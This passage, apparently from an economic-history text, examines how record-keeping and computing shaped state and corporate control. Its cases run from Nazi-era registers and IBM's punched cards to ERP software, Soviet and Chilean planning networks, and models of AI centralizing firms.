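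Historians disagree about how much of the gap between the countries the register explains. The refugees had already lived under the Nazis, so they had more reason than Dutch Jews to distrust officials and to go into hiding early. The SS and German police also had more power under the civilian regime in the Netherlands than under the military government in Belgium, and part of France had no German occupation until November 1942. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, attribute much of the difference to German police control of deportations from the Netherlands, and to hiding networks that developed there only after most of the trains had left. Marnix Croes found large differences in survival between Dutch municipalities, which a register covering the whole country cannot explain by itself.

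The register almost certainly made Jews easier to find, but we can't tell how many more people died because of it by comparing three countries that differed in so many ways.

René Carmille, who ran France's national statistics service, was enthusiastic about punched cards. The journalist Edwin Black, in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), presents him as a saboteur who made sure his machines never processed the answers identifying Jews. Carmille did work for the resistance. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau the following January. Seltzer and Anderson, by contrast, criticize him as one of the statisticians who used the occupation to propose large new data collections, which put vulnerable people at further risk. They suspect the motive was professional zeal.

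Both descriptions could be true of the same man at different times. It is hard to say how many lives his obstruction saved, because the police in Paris did not depend on him. After Jews in the Paris region had to register in October 1940, the police official André Tulard built an ordinary paper card file covering about 150,000 people, sorted by name, street, nationality and occupation. French police used it in July 1942 to arrest about 13,000 Jews in two days.

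### IBM and the Nazi census

IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, processed the 1933 census for Prussia, which had about 41 million people. That census asked about religion. The 1939 census also asked whether each of a person's grandparents was Jewish, so it identified people of Jewish descent who had never belonged to a Jewish community. Dehomag leased its machines, designed cards for each customer and maintained the equipment, so its staff worked closely with German agencies throughout the 1930s.

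Black argues that IBM's New York headquarters knew a great deal about this business and protected it, and that punched cards helped the Nazis identify, deport and kill Jews as quickly as they did. He accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but thinks it would have been slower and smaller. Historians such as Michael Thad Allen objected that Black greatly exaggerated the machines' importance.

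Evidence about deportation lists favors the critics. Leander Heldring's *The Cost of State-Building* (2025) describes how officials in Leipzig prepared a deportation transport in January 1942. The Gestapo had the local Jewish council draw up a list of names, then city officials added names they thought were missing and crossed off people they believed dead or unavailable. This work did not require punched cards. Germany had kept local population registries for a century, and *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* (2020) describes how both civil officials and police used the personal information in them to govern.

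Black's evidence about the company's conduct is stronger than his evidence about the speed and size of the killing. IBM's subsidiary did supply and service machines for a regime that was openly persecuting Jews, and the census results showed that regime in detail where they lived. To support his claim about the killing, Black contrasts the Netherlands, where officials registered Jews efficiently with the help of punched cards, with France, where registration was disorganized. But the two occupations differed in too many other ways for that contrast to show how much the machines contributed.

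### Prussian towns under Nazi rule

Heldring compares places within one country and under the same regime, though he studies the quality of local government rather than its machines. Economists often expect a professional civil service to restrain politicians, since officials may delay cruel or illegal orders. But a capable civil service might also carry out such orders more effectively. Heldring tests these possibilities on towns that had different administrative histories before the Nazis governed them all.

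In 1808, after its defeat by Napoleon, Prussia began giving its towns elected councils and wide freedom to run their own affairs. Other German states reformed later or less thoroughly, and a Bavarian edict of 1808 barred municipalities from hiring any staff without approval. Prussia united Germany in 1871. Heldring compares 525 municipalities within 50 kilometers of Prussia's border as it stood that year, on either side of it. Neighboring towns should be alike in most respects other than whether they had been Prussian. He finds no significant differences at the border in medieval pogroms, Jewish population or votes for the Nazi party.

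For deportations he uses records from the German Federal Archives, which give a place and date for 119,479 people deported between 1941 and 1944. He allows for the number of Jews living in each municipality in 1939. His main results are:

| Comparison | Formerly Prussian places |
|---|---|
| Deportations near the border | about 37% higher |
| Deportations per local official | about 16% higher |
| Deportations in months when a transport came, compared with other months | about 30% higher |
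| Deportations from different stops of the same train | about 74% higher |
| Antisemitic attacks, 1930–33 | no difference |

The 37% is an approximation from a logarithmic scale, and Heldring gives the exact figure as 45%. In a typical municipality near the border, that difference meant about 126 people deported instead of 88. The 74% estimate covers all of Germany and falls to about the level of the other estimates when he excludes Berlin.

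The comparison within a single train is useful because the guards, the route and the destination were the same at every stop. The attacks before 1933 help test whether people in Prussian towns simply hated Jews more. Nazi thugs carried out most of the 744 incidents in Heldring's data without systematic help from local government, so greater hatred in those towns should have led to more attacks there.

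Prussian towns were also better at ordinary administration. They collected about half a standard deviation more tax per person, and the difference was nearly identical before and after 1933. They divided work among more specialized offices and were less likely to send out-of-date figures to the national yearbook of city statistics. Heldring concludes that the skills were general. Local officials had no experience of deportation, but they knew how to keep addresses up to date and move people around a city. In Leipzig they provided a school gymnasium as an assembly point, and later the labor office and trams to take people there.

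The border comparison has some weaknesses. Its main estimate is about small towns and the countryside, because it leaves out big cities or treats them separately, and nearly all the large Jewish communities were in big cities. One technical check is also puzzling. Heldring tests whether municipalities bunch up on one side of the border and concludes from a p-value of 0.005 that they do not, although a value that low would normally suggest that they do. The comparison between stops on one train does not depend on that check.

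Prussia also remained a state within Germany after 1871 and kept its own policies until 1932, so the difference at the border could come from anything Prussia did up to that year, not only from the early reforms. Even so, local government in these towns outlasted the kingdom that reformed it, the empire that followed and the Weimar Republic. When the Nazis took power in 1933, they inherited a working administration that others had built for roads, schools and taxes.

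Good administration had this effect mainly in municipalities where the Nazi vote in 1933 was above the median, and in regions whose party leaders had been keenest on early deportations. The effect was also stronger where local government was more hierarchical and more of its white-collar staff were tenured officials. These patterns are only suggestive, because places with many Nazi voters differed from others in many other ways. They fit the idea that local officials could refuse or delay more easily where the public and their superiors were less committed.

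Some officials used what they knew to protect people. Friedrich Lehmann, head of the finance department in Frankfurt, got Jews taken off transports and hid a Jewish woman, Erna Buttermilch, in his house in 1944. In Leipzig, the Leopold family went into hiding and the Gestapo wrongly assumed that they had killed themselves. Discretion and poor coordination saved lives in these cases, though they would be faults in an office that pays pensions.

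### Records that are safer to keep

After the war, the Dutch government removed the question about religion from its census and population register and deliberately kept the register decentralized. A French law of 1978 forbade keeping computer records of a person's racial origins, religion, political opinions or union membership. These rules protect people even if a later government is hostile, because it cannot search for information that was never recorded. A confidentiality law is weaker protection because a government can repeal it after collecting the information, as happened to Japanese Americans.

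Leaving facts out also has drawbacks. Seltzer and Anderson point out that some minority groups in Britain and the United States have asked for more detailed questions about race and ethnicity, because they need the figures to prove discrimination and claim help. No one can know in advance which facts will turn out to be dangerous, either. Persecutors have sometimes singled out people for living in cities, having an advanced education or just being able to read, and a government needs to know some of those things to run a school system.

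## Company-wide software and control from headquarters

Social Security's punched cards tracked only each worker's wages, but a company has to track orders, stock, machines, staff and money together, because a change in one usually affects the others. Large companies that bought computers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly computerized one department at a time, so the sales office, the warehouse and the accountants had separate files that often didn't match. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software put these records into one database for the whole company. Managers at headquarters could then see almost immediately what was happening in a distant factory. But the factory's managers also learned much more about the rest of the company, so it was not obvious whether headquarters or the factory would end up making more of the decisions.

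### One order through a shared database

Suppose a factory makes truck exhausts, and a customer orders 200 of them at €100 each. With an ERP system, the order goes through these steps:

1. A sales clerk enters the order, and the software checks the customer's unpaid bills against its credit limit.
2. The software finds 120 exhausts in the warehouse and reserves them, so that nobody can promise them to another customer.
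3. It schedules production of the other 80. Each needs one filter and the factory has only 50, so it drafts a purchase order for 30 more.
4. Workers record the 80 exhausts as finished. The stock of filters falls by 80, and the accounts add the cost of materials and labour to the value of finished goods.
5. The warehouse ships all 200. At a cost of €70 each, the accounts record an expense of €14,000.
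6. The software issues an invoice for €20,000. It debits the customer's account and credits sales, much as a clerk in Bruges would have done by hand.
7. The customer pays, and the software debits cash and credits the customer's account.

With company-wide software, nobody has to type an order in twice. With separate departmental records, a sales clerk might promise 120 exhausts based on last Friday's stock list, although a colleague sold 100 of them on Monday. The factory would learn of the order from a paper form, the accountants from a delivery note, and headquarters would see only a monthly total. Even if every department kept accurate records of its own work, nobody would know whether the order would arrive on time.

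Before a company installs a shared database, its plants also have to agree on what counts as a finished exhaust, how to number the parts and who may approve a purchase. This is a form of codification, and a plant that did things differently has to change its habits or pay for special programming. An error also spreads further, because purchasing, production and accounts all use the same wrong number. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that existed only in its Horizon accounting software.

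The best-known ERP system of the 1990s was R/3, released in 1992 by SAP, a German company that five former IBM engineers had founded in 1972. It ran on networks of smaller computers, without a mainframe, so many more companies could use it. Late in the decade, some companies also bought new software because their old programs could not handle dates after 1999. SAP's revenue grew about tenfold between 1992 and 1998. By 2006, ERP made up just under a third of what large American companies spent on application software, according to an industry estimate in Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*.

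Installing company-wide software could go badly wrong. In July 1999 the American chocolate maker Hershey switched to a $112 million system that combined R/3 with software from two other suppliers, just as shops were placing their Halloween orders. Hershey had plenty of sweets in its warehouses but failed to deliver about $100 million worth of orders on time.

### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Retail chains could centralize control more than most manufacturers because their hundreds of shops do nearly the same work. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter that models how AI could centralize decisions, describes two American chains that centralized control in this way before modern AI.

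Mrs. Fields Cookies sold freshly baked cookies, so its shop managers had to judge demand throughout the day to avoid losing sales or throwing cookies away. In the 1980s headquarters took over this judgement with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic to generate instructions for each shop on when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. For instance, if a shop expected 60 customers in an hour and only 40 came, software like this could shrink the next batch and send someone out with samples.

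The company took these decisions away from managers on purpose. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," co-founder Debbi Fields told a journalist in 1987. She said the manager's job was to execute the plan. Managers still had to serve customers and run a team, but they needed much less of the tacit knowledge that had made some better than others at planning a day's baking. The company could also copy the rules to a new shop without finding another manager who had that knowledge.

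Walmart's problem was the number of different products it sold. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through the largest private satellite network then in the country, so staff there could see sales of each item in each store as they happened. By 1991 it had added Retail Link, a system that generated restocking orders for each store and showed suppliers the same live sales data. Specialists in Bentonville, each responsible for a category of goods, replaced store managers in deciding which items to stock and how many. They also negotiated directly with manufacturers.

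People could not do this by hand. A chain with 1,000 stores and 50,000 items in each has 50 million stock levels to watch. A buyer who checked one every minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 400 years to check them all. Software can apply a restocking rule to all of them every night and show the buyer only the unusual cases. This greatly increases the chain's processing capacity without requiring more buyers.

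Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose Mrs. Fields and Walmart as early and striking examples, so the two cases cannot show how often such software moves decisions to headquarters. They also don't compare either company with similar shops that still did their own planning.

### The cost of knowing and the cost of asking

Bloom and colleagues studied a broader sample of companies and found that the answer depends on the type of technology. They start from co-author Luis Garicano's theory about who in a hierarchy should solve which problems. A plant manager can either learn to solve a problem or ask headquarters. Learning requires training and information, while asking takes up the time of headquarters staff. The most efficient arrangement is usually for the plant manager to handle common problems and pass rare ones up.

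The same choice determines a manager's span of control. Let *F* be the share of problems that each subordinate solves alone, and *h* the fraction of the manager's time that a subordinate would take up by asking about everything. Each subordinate then uses *h*(1 − *F*) of the manager's time, so the span is

*s* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*)).

If *h* is 0.25 and subordinates solve 80% of their problems, the manager can direct 20 people.

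Information technology makes it easier for subordinates to find answers themselves. If better data lets them solve 90% of their problems, the manager's span rises to 40 and each subordinate has more autonomy. Communication technology makes it easier to ask the manager, which lowers *h*, but it also gives subordinates less reason to learn, so *F*, the share of problems they solve themselves, falls. If *h* drops to 0.2 and *F* to 70%, the span shrinks to about 17. If *F* drops only to 78%, the span grows to about 23. In both cases, more decisions move up to the manager.

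Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with ambassadors, who once had to decide on war and peace themselves and now take instructions from home. Conductors on the Erie Railroad similarly came to take instructions by telegraph. Nurses, by contrast, now make more decisions, because better information lets them diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

ERP should help a plant manager the way better information helps a nurse. If a fire closes the exhaust factory's filter supplier, the manager can look up how many filters are left and which orders are most urgent, then move filters to those orders and find another supplier, without waiting for headquarters.

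### What happened in 950 firms

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers. The sample has 950 manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees in the United States and seven European countries. To reduce bias, the interviewers knew nothing about a firm's performance and did not tell managers that their answers were being scored. A market research company supplied separate data on each firm's software and networks.

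Four questions measured a plant manager's autonomy from headquarters: how much the manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. Others covered whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The table compares firms that had fully adopted a technology with similar firms that had not. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps workers and engineers design parts and run machines.

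| Technology | Makes cheaper | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Knowing | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations higher |
| Intranet | Asking | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| CAD/CAM | Knowing | Workers control pace and tasks | about 10 percentage points more likely |
| Intranet | Asking | Workers control pace and tasks | about 4 points less likely, but not statistically significant |
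| CAD/CAM | Knowing | People reporting to plant manager | about 28% more |
| Intranet | Asking | People reporting to plant manager | no clear difference |

These results fit the theory, but the effects on plant managers are modest. The figures for CAD/CAM also come from few firms, because only about 3% of the sample's plants had it.

The opposite effects of ERP and intranets are the best evidence for the theory, because firms with one tended to have the other too. Both technologies should have moved decisions up if they mainly helped headquarters monitor plants, or down if they mainly helped plants coordinate directly with each other. An unmeasured difference between firms could explain the results only if it was associated with more autonomy where there was ERP and less where there was an intranet.

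Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in technology use that were unrelated to how firms preferred to organize themselves. Firms closer to SAP's head office in Walldorf, Germany, were more likely to use ERP, and distance should not otherwise affect a plant manager's autonomy. Using only the differences in ERP use that distance explains, they estimated that ERP raises autonomy by about 1.9 standard deviations. This is ten times the simple estimate and comes from only 165 interviews in continental Europe, so the direction is more believable than the size. Distance predicted which firms bought SAP's software but not which bought other makes, as expected if distance affects ERP use through SAP. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of leased telephone lines and got another large but imprecise estimate in the expected direction. They acknowledge that both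 methods have limited statistical power.

### Facts or instructions

Managers at Mrs. Fields got a powerful information system but were left with fewer decisions to make, which seems to contradict the finding on ERP. A likely explanation is that ERP gives plant managers facts about filters and orders but leaves someone to work out what to do, whereas the Mrs. Fields software gave shop managers instructions. In terms of the theory, it reduced *h*, the burden of asking, almost to zero, because an instruction about the next batch of dough took up nobody's time at headquarters. A shop manager then has little reason to learn to predict demand, and one set of rules can serve as many shops as the company can open.

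The survey also measured who made decisions, but not how closely headquarters watched those people. A plant manager who can hire freely counts as autonomous even if headquarters checks the plant's costs every morning. ERP makes this monitoring easier. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms, IT managers thought ERP improved information for top managers about as much as for middle managers. McCallum's division superintendents had a similar mix of freedom and supervision.

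More autonomy in each plant can help a company grow. If plant managers need less help, headquarters has time for more plants, so the theory predicts that ERP widens headquarters' own span of control. Bloom and colleagues had no direct measure of that span, but they found that firms with ERP were more likely to have more than one plant. This doesn't show that the software made them grow, because firms with several plants also have more reason to buy ERP.

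### Does information technology make firms larger?

An early study, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1991), found instead that firms became smaller on average after their industries invested in information technology, with the clearest effects after two or three years. Coase's theory predicts this if computers make outside suppliers easier to use.

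More recent American data link IT spending to larger firms. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses Census Bureau records on about 5,000 firms. In a summary of an early version, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported that from 2004 to 2013 an extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. The revised paper still finds a clear increase in sales but a smaller and more ambiguous effect on headcount, a pattern it calls "scale without mass".

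Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to get closer to cause and effect by following the same firms over time and allowing for lasting differences between them. They also use the share of workers in each industry who have sedentary jobs. These workers are more likely to use computers, so industries with many of them adopted IT earlier and more heavily for reasons unrelated to any one firm's success. But those industries differ in other ways too. Banks, for example, have many desk workers but also went through waves of mergers and changes in regulation.

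Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, used the same measure of sedentary work to study proprietary IT, the systems that firms develop for their own use. He concluded that these systems explain most of the rise in industry concentration, the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms. He also concluded that the top four firms in each industry gained the most. The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because any flaw in the sedentary-work measure would affect both.

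Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, use French data to argue for a mechanism closer to control loss. They found that larger firms use more IT relative to their other inputs. In the 2019 version by Lashkari and colleagues, this holds from firms with a few workers up to multinationals with tens of thousands. It also holds when they measure size by the number of plants or organizational layers. They argue that firms become harder to organize as they grow and that IT offsets some of this difficulty. When IT gets cheaper, large firms therefore save the most, cut their prices and take market share from small ones.

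To estimate how firms respond to the price of software, Lashkari and colleagues combined economy-wide changes with differences in firms' exposure to them. They then put the actual fall in IT prices from 1990 to 2007 into a model of the French economy, which produced about half the observed rise in the largest firms' market share. That estimate depends on the model's explanation of why large firms use more IT being roughly right. They also found that IT is a poor substitute for workers and other inputs, so in their model cheaper IT mostly makes large firms more competitive without replacing their staff.

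In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues use American census data since 1982 to show that sales became more concentrated in a few very productive firms, and that workers' share of income fell most in industries where concentration rose most. Most of that fall came from sales moving to firms that already spent less of their revenue on wages. They do not try to isolate the effect of software. Technology could explain these findings, but so could globalization, since more competition across borders would also help the most productive firms.

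Concentration has other explanations. Firms can grow by buying competitors, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that "add-on" deals, in which investors buy a company to merge it into one they already own, rose from 43% of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. Software may make the combined company easier to run, but cheap finance could drive the purchases. Information can also raise a firm's profits without making it better at serving its customers. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, find that American firms' forecasts have become much more accurate since the early 2000s, and that this improvement is closely linked to firm size. They note that better information helps a firm produce efficiently but also helps it charge each customer the most that customer will pay.

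### More places under one head office

The number of places a firm runs is a better measure of its institutional scale than its sales, since a firm can double its sales without directing more people. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found that firms with more IT per worker had more establishments and operated in more postal areas and industries. They think the firms were copying their best routines, as the pharmacy chain CVS did when it used software to install the same digital process in 4,000 pharmacies. But the measured effect is small. A 1% increase in IT spending per worker was associated with 0.03% more establishments, so if the relationship held for large changes, doubling the spending would add only about 2%.

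Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's *The Industrial Revolution in Services* traces the rise in national concentration between 1977 and 2013 to services, retail and wholesale. It finds that firms in the industries that became more concentrated expanded entirely by entering more local markets, while their average establishment shrank in number of employees. Over the same period, the largest tenth of retail firms increased their share of retail employment by about 23%, so more of the industry's workers and sales came under the head offices of the largest firms.

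## Central planning by computer, and whether AI makes it workable

Walmart plans the stock of thousands of shops from one office, but it buys from suppliers who could sell to somebody else, so it can compare its costs with outside prices. A government that owned every supplier could not make that comparison. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether such a government could still plan sensibly. Some thought computers settled the question, but AI has now reopened it for companies as well as states.

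### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He accepted that people under socialism could still swap consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, so those goods would have prices. But the state would own all the mines and machines, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Suppose planners want more energy and can either dam a river or extend a coal mine. The two projects need different amounts of steel, cement and skilled labour, and without prices the planners cannot add these up to see which costs less.

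In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme the board starts with arbitrary prices, then raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. If it sets steel at 60 a ton, and factories order 140 tons but mills offer only 60, the board raises the price. At 120, factories order 80 tons and mills offer 120, so the board lowers it. At 100, factories order 100 tons and mills offer the same amount, so the board can stop. This is hard to do for a whole economy because a new steel price also changes the cost of tractors, which changes the cost of grain, so the board has to adjust thousands of prices together.

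In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were writing his old essay again, he would answer the critics with "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve all the equations in less than a second. It would also spare people the gains and losses that occur while a market finds the right prices by trial and error. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he saw no point in replacing the market for consumer goods.

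Lange's computer dealt with only one of the two obstacles that Hayek described in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The other is that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper may earn a living by knowing which tramp steamer is about to leave port half empty. National statistics on shipping capacity combine that steamer with all the others, so the planner never learns that it has room.

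The other obstacle is that no single mind could take everything into account even if it received all the facts. Hayek thought prices avoid this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

Computers have largely removed the second obstacle where the facts are already known. A standard method for solving *n* linear equations takes about ⅔*n*³ steps of arithmetic, or 670,000 trillion steps for a million products. The BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the late 1960s, did about a million steps a second and would have needed some 21,000 years. The fastest supercomputers now do more than a million trillion steps a second and could in principle finish in less than a second. The equations of a real economy are messier, but most products use only a few of the others as inputs, which makes the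 work much easier. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) revived the case for planning partly on these grounds. However, faster arithmetic does not supply facts the planner lacks, such as the existence of the half-empty steamer.

### The Soviet network that the ministries blocked

In the early 1960s, Soviet computer scientists began designing a national computer network, the All-State Automated System (OGAS), which they hoped would rescue the command economy by automating its central planning. Its main promoter, Viktor Glushkov, ran a cybernetics institute. He imagined a computer centre in Moscow, about 200 more in other cities and as many as 20,000 local ones, sending figures on production and supplies over telephone lines.

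The historian Benjamin Peters writes in *The Soviet InterNyet* that Glushkov went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to present the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. According to the New East Digital Archive, the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised to back it. Neither attended. The finance minister refused to support the network, and officials disagreed about which ministry would run it, according to the podcast The History of Computing (2020). The government then built separate systems for individual factories and ministries, and many of these systems could not exchange data.

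The ministries had good reason to resist. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 tractors a year, but its director tells the ministry it can make 800. The planners set a target of 850, the factory makes 880, and he earns a bonus. If he had been honest, the target would have been 1,000, and one late delivery of steel would have cost him the bonus. The ministry looked good when its factories met their targets, so it had little reason to expose him. A network that sent real stock and output figures to Moscow threatened both the director and the ministry.

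Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that competition among self-interested institutions defeated the Soviet network project. In America, by contrast, the state paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and researchers worked together on it. In Peters's words, quoted by e-flux, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) similarly follows the proposals through the many Party and government agencies that kept revising them. A reviewer at Danny Reviews thinks Peters makes too much of Soviet institutional culture.

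OGAS might also have failed because the Soviet Union had too few computers. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) reports that the country had 5,500 working computers in January 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States, and that its factories built only about 350 BESM-6 computers in 20 years. We can't tell whether the network would have improved planning, because the ministries stopped it.

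### Cybersyn

Chile tried something much smaller at almost the same time. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to companies. Beer arrived in November 1971.

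The national computer centre could spare them time on only one mainframe. Beer therefore designed a system around telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, and the team found 400 of them unused in a warehouse. Cybersyn had four parts:

- a telex network linking factories to the development agency
- software that looked for unusual changes in each factory's figures
- a simulator of the Chilean economy
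- an operations room where officials could see the results

The software worked on one factory at a time. If a cement plant that usually made 500 tons a day made 430, the software estimated whether the drop was temporary or the start of a decline. Officials could focus on the plants in trouble without reading long monthly reports from every plant. Beer designed the system to alert the plant first and give it some time to solve the problem itself before the agency stepped in.

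In October 1972 truck owners across Chile went on strike, hoping to halt the economy. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, track its own trucks, and send fuel and materials where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, that only Cybersyn's telex network was of real use to Allende. The officials who used it to coordinate trucks did not need the forecasting software or the operations room. The software ran, but its warnings came too late to help, and the screens in the operations room showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. Beer had promised that factories would hear of problems first, but staff alerted the factory, the telex room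 and the project director at the same time. The strike ended in a political compromise, when Allende brought generals into his cabinet.

In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards (2026) tried to measure Cybersyn's effect. The strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Edwards estimated how badly each of 20 sectors should have suffered, given its dependence on trucks and suppliers, and compared that with what happened. The four sectors the government had prioritized did an average of 17 index points better than predicted. This is weak evidence, because four sectors picked at random would lead the others by that much about one time in ten. The successful sectors also had simple supply chains and help from the army. Food and beverages, which needed coordination most, gained nothing measurable from priority status.

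By then Flores had come to doubt that technology could save the government. Cybersyn could not bring in foreign credit, raise the price of copper or stop runaway inflation. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, which ended the project.

### What better computers would not have fixed

Two of the worst disasters of central planning resulted from misused information in one case and false information in the other, not from slow calculation. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s but used it to extract as much grain as possible, and five million people died of hunger. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain that the villages could not spare, and more than 30 million people starved.

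Better measurement might have saved lives in China if the leaders had wanted to hear the truth. In Ukraine it could have made the famine worse by helping officials find the last hidden grain. An AI system that removes both of Hayek's obstacles would therefore make a planner more effective without improving the planner's aims.

### A model of AI and headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat Hayek's two obstacles as quantities that AI can change. Their model is about who should own a firm's assets, and it starts with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Each can make an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes. They try harder if they expect to keep more of the proceeds, which depends on who owns the cafés.

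The three share the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It pays each of them the average of what they add when they join the business, taken over all possible orders of joining. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what a café can earn by itself. In a sixth, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third, the manager joins last.

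The outcome then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the value of an extra hour of effort when headquarters directs both cafés, divided by its value when headquarters directs only one. If bulk buying and shared advertising make the hour worth 50% more, λ is 1.5. Local autonomy, α, is the share of an hour's value that a manager could still earn without headquarters. It is 0 if the café is worthless outside the chain and 1 if the manager would do just as well alone.

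Let *v* be the value of a manager's extra hour when working with headquarters in one café. The third of cases in which the manager joins last are the same whoever owns the cafés. The other cases give the manager an incentive of λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns them, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. Headquarters also tries at least as hard when it is the owner. This leads to the first proposition: centralized ownership produces more in total if

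λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

The second proposition covers Hayek's local knowledge. Suppose only the manager knows how to run the café profitably, and cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters would gain nothing from owning the ovens without the manager, so owning them does not affect how hard headquarters works. But a manager who owns the ovens could carry on without headquarters, and so has more reason to learn about the customers. In this case the managers should own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be.

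Codifying the manager's knowledge removes this advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI systems that read old paper records, learn how experts work from transcripts, and find patterns that no expert had noticed. Once a central database or model contains the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own that knowledge too, and the first proposition applies again.

In the third proposition, headquarters has *N* local managers but a processing capacity of only *K* units. If the managers are alike, centralized ownership produces more in total when

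λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2. The thresholds are:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (*K*) | λ must exceed | λ must exceed if the other cafés carry on uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If coordination makes effort worth 50% more, headquarters passes this test once it can process 81 of the 100 cafés. In the model, it can reach that number with the same number of managers, so AI that raises *K* is a scale-enabling capability.

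The middle column assumes that when headquarters owns a café but cannot process it, the manager's effort there earns nothing in the part of the calculation that involves working with headquarters alone. This is harsh, because in practice headquarters could leave that manager to get on with the job, as McCallum left the timetable to his superintendents. The last column instead assumes that such a café produces what it would without any coordination. Centralized ownership then wins much more easily at low values of *K*, and extra processing capacity makes less difference, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula probably overstates how much a lack of capacity used to hold large firms back.

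All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the model, centralized ownership wins whenever λ is above the threshold, and it may still win when λ is below it, because the thresholds leave out the extra effort that headquarters makes when it is the owner. Nobody has measured λ or α for a real company, so the formula gives the direction of AI's effect but cannot be used to predict how large a firm will become.

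The step from a café chain to a whole economy is larger still, because a chain can compare its own bakery's costs with the price of bread from outside, while Mises's planners have no outside prices. The economist Avi Goldfarb, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, questions whether their model supports broad conclusions about Hayek and command economies. The model gives more support to the prediction that AI will favour larger, more centralized firms than to any claim that AI could replace markets.

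### False reports and rare cases

The model assumes that headquarters receives true information. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell doubt that AI will ensure this. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and officials have responded by inflating their growth figures. If the leaders come to rely on AI summaries of local paperwork, officials can tell their staff to write it so that the AI summarizes it favourably.

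AI can also make lying harder. If the director of the tractor factory hides a fifth of its capacity, he has to explain its electricity bills, its steel deliveries and the number of trucks at its gate. A human inspector might compare these once a year, but software could do it for every factory every night. The director would still want to lie, but he would need more help. Farrell and Shalizi think either side could gain the advantage, depending on the details of the technology and how people respond.

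AI can also get rare cases wrong, even when everyone is honest. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in unusual situations. A planner's model that handles 99% of a million weekly orders correctly still gets 10,000 wrong, and these will tend to be the unusual ones. Farrell and Shalizi add that an official who meets a strange case can rethink what a policy is for, while an algorithm may apply its usual categories with unjustified confidence.

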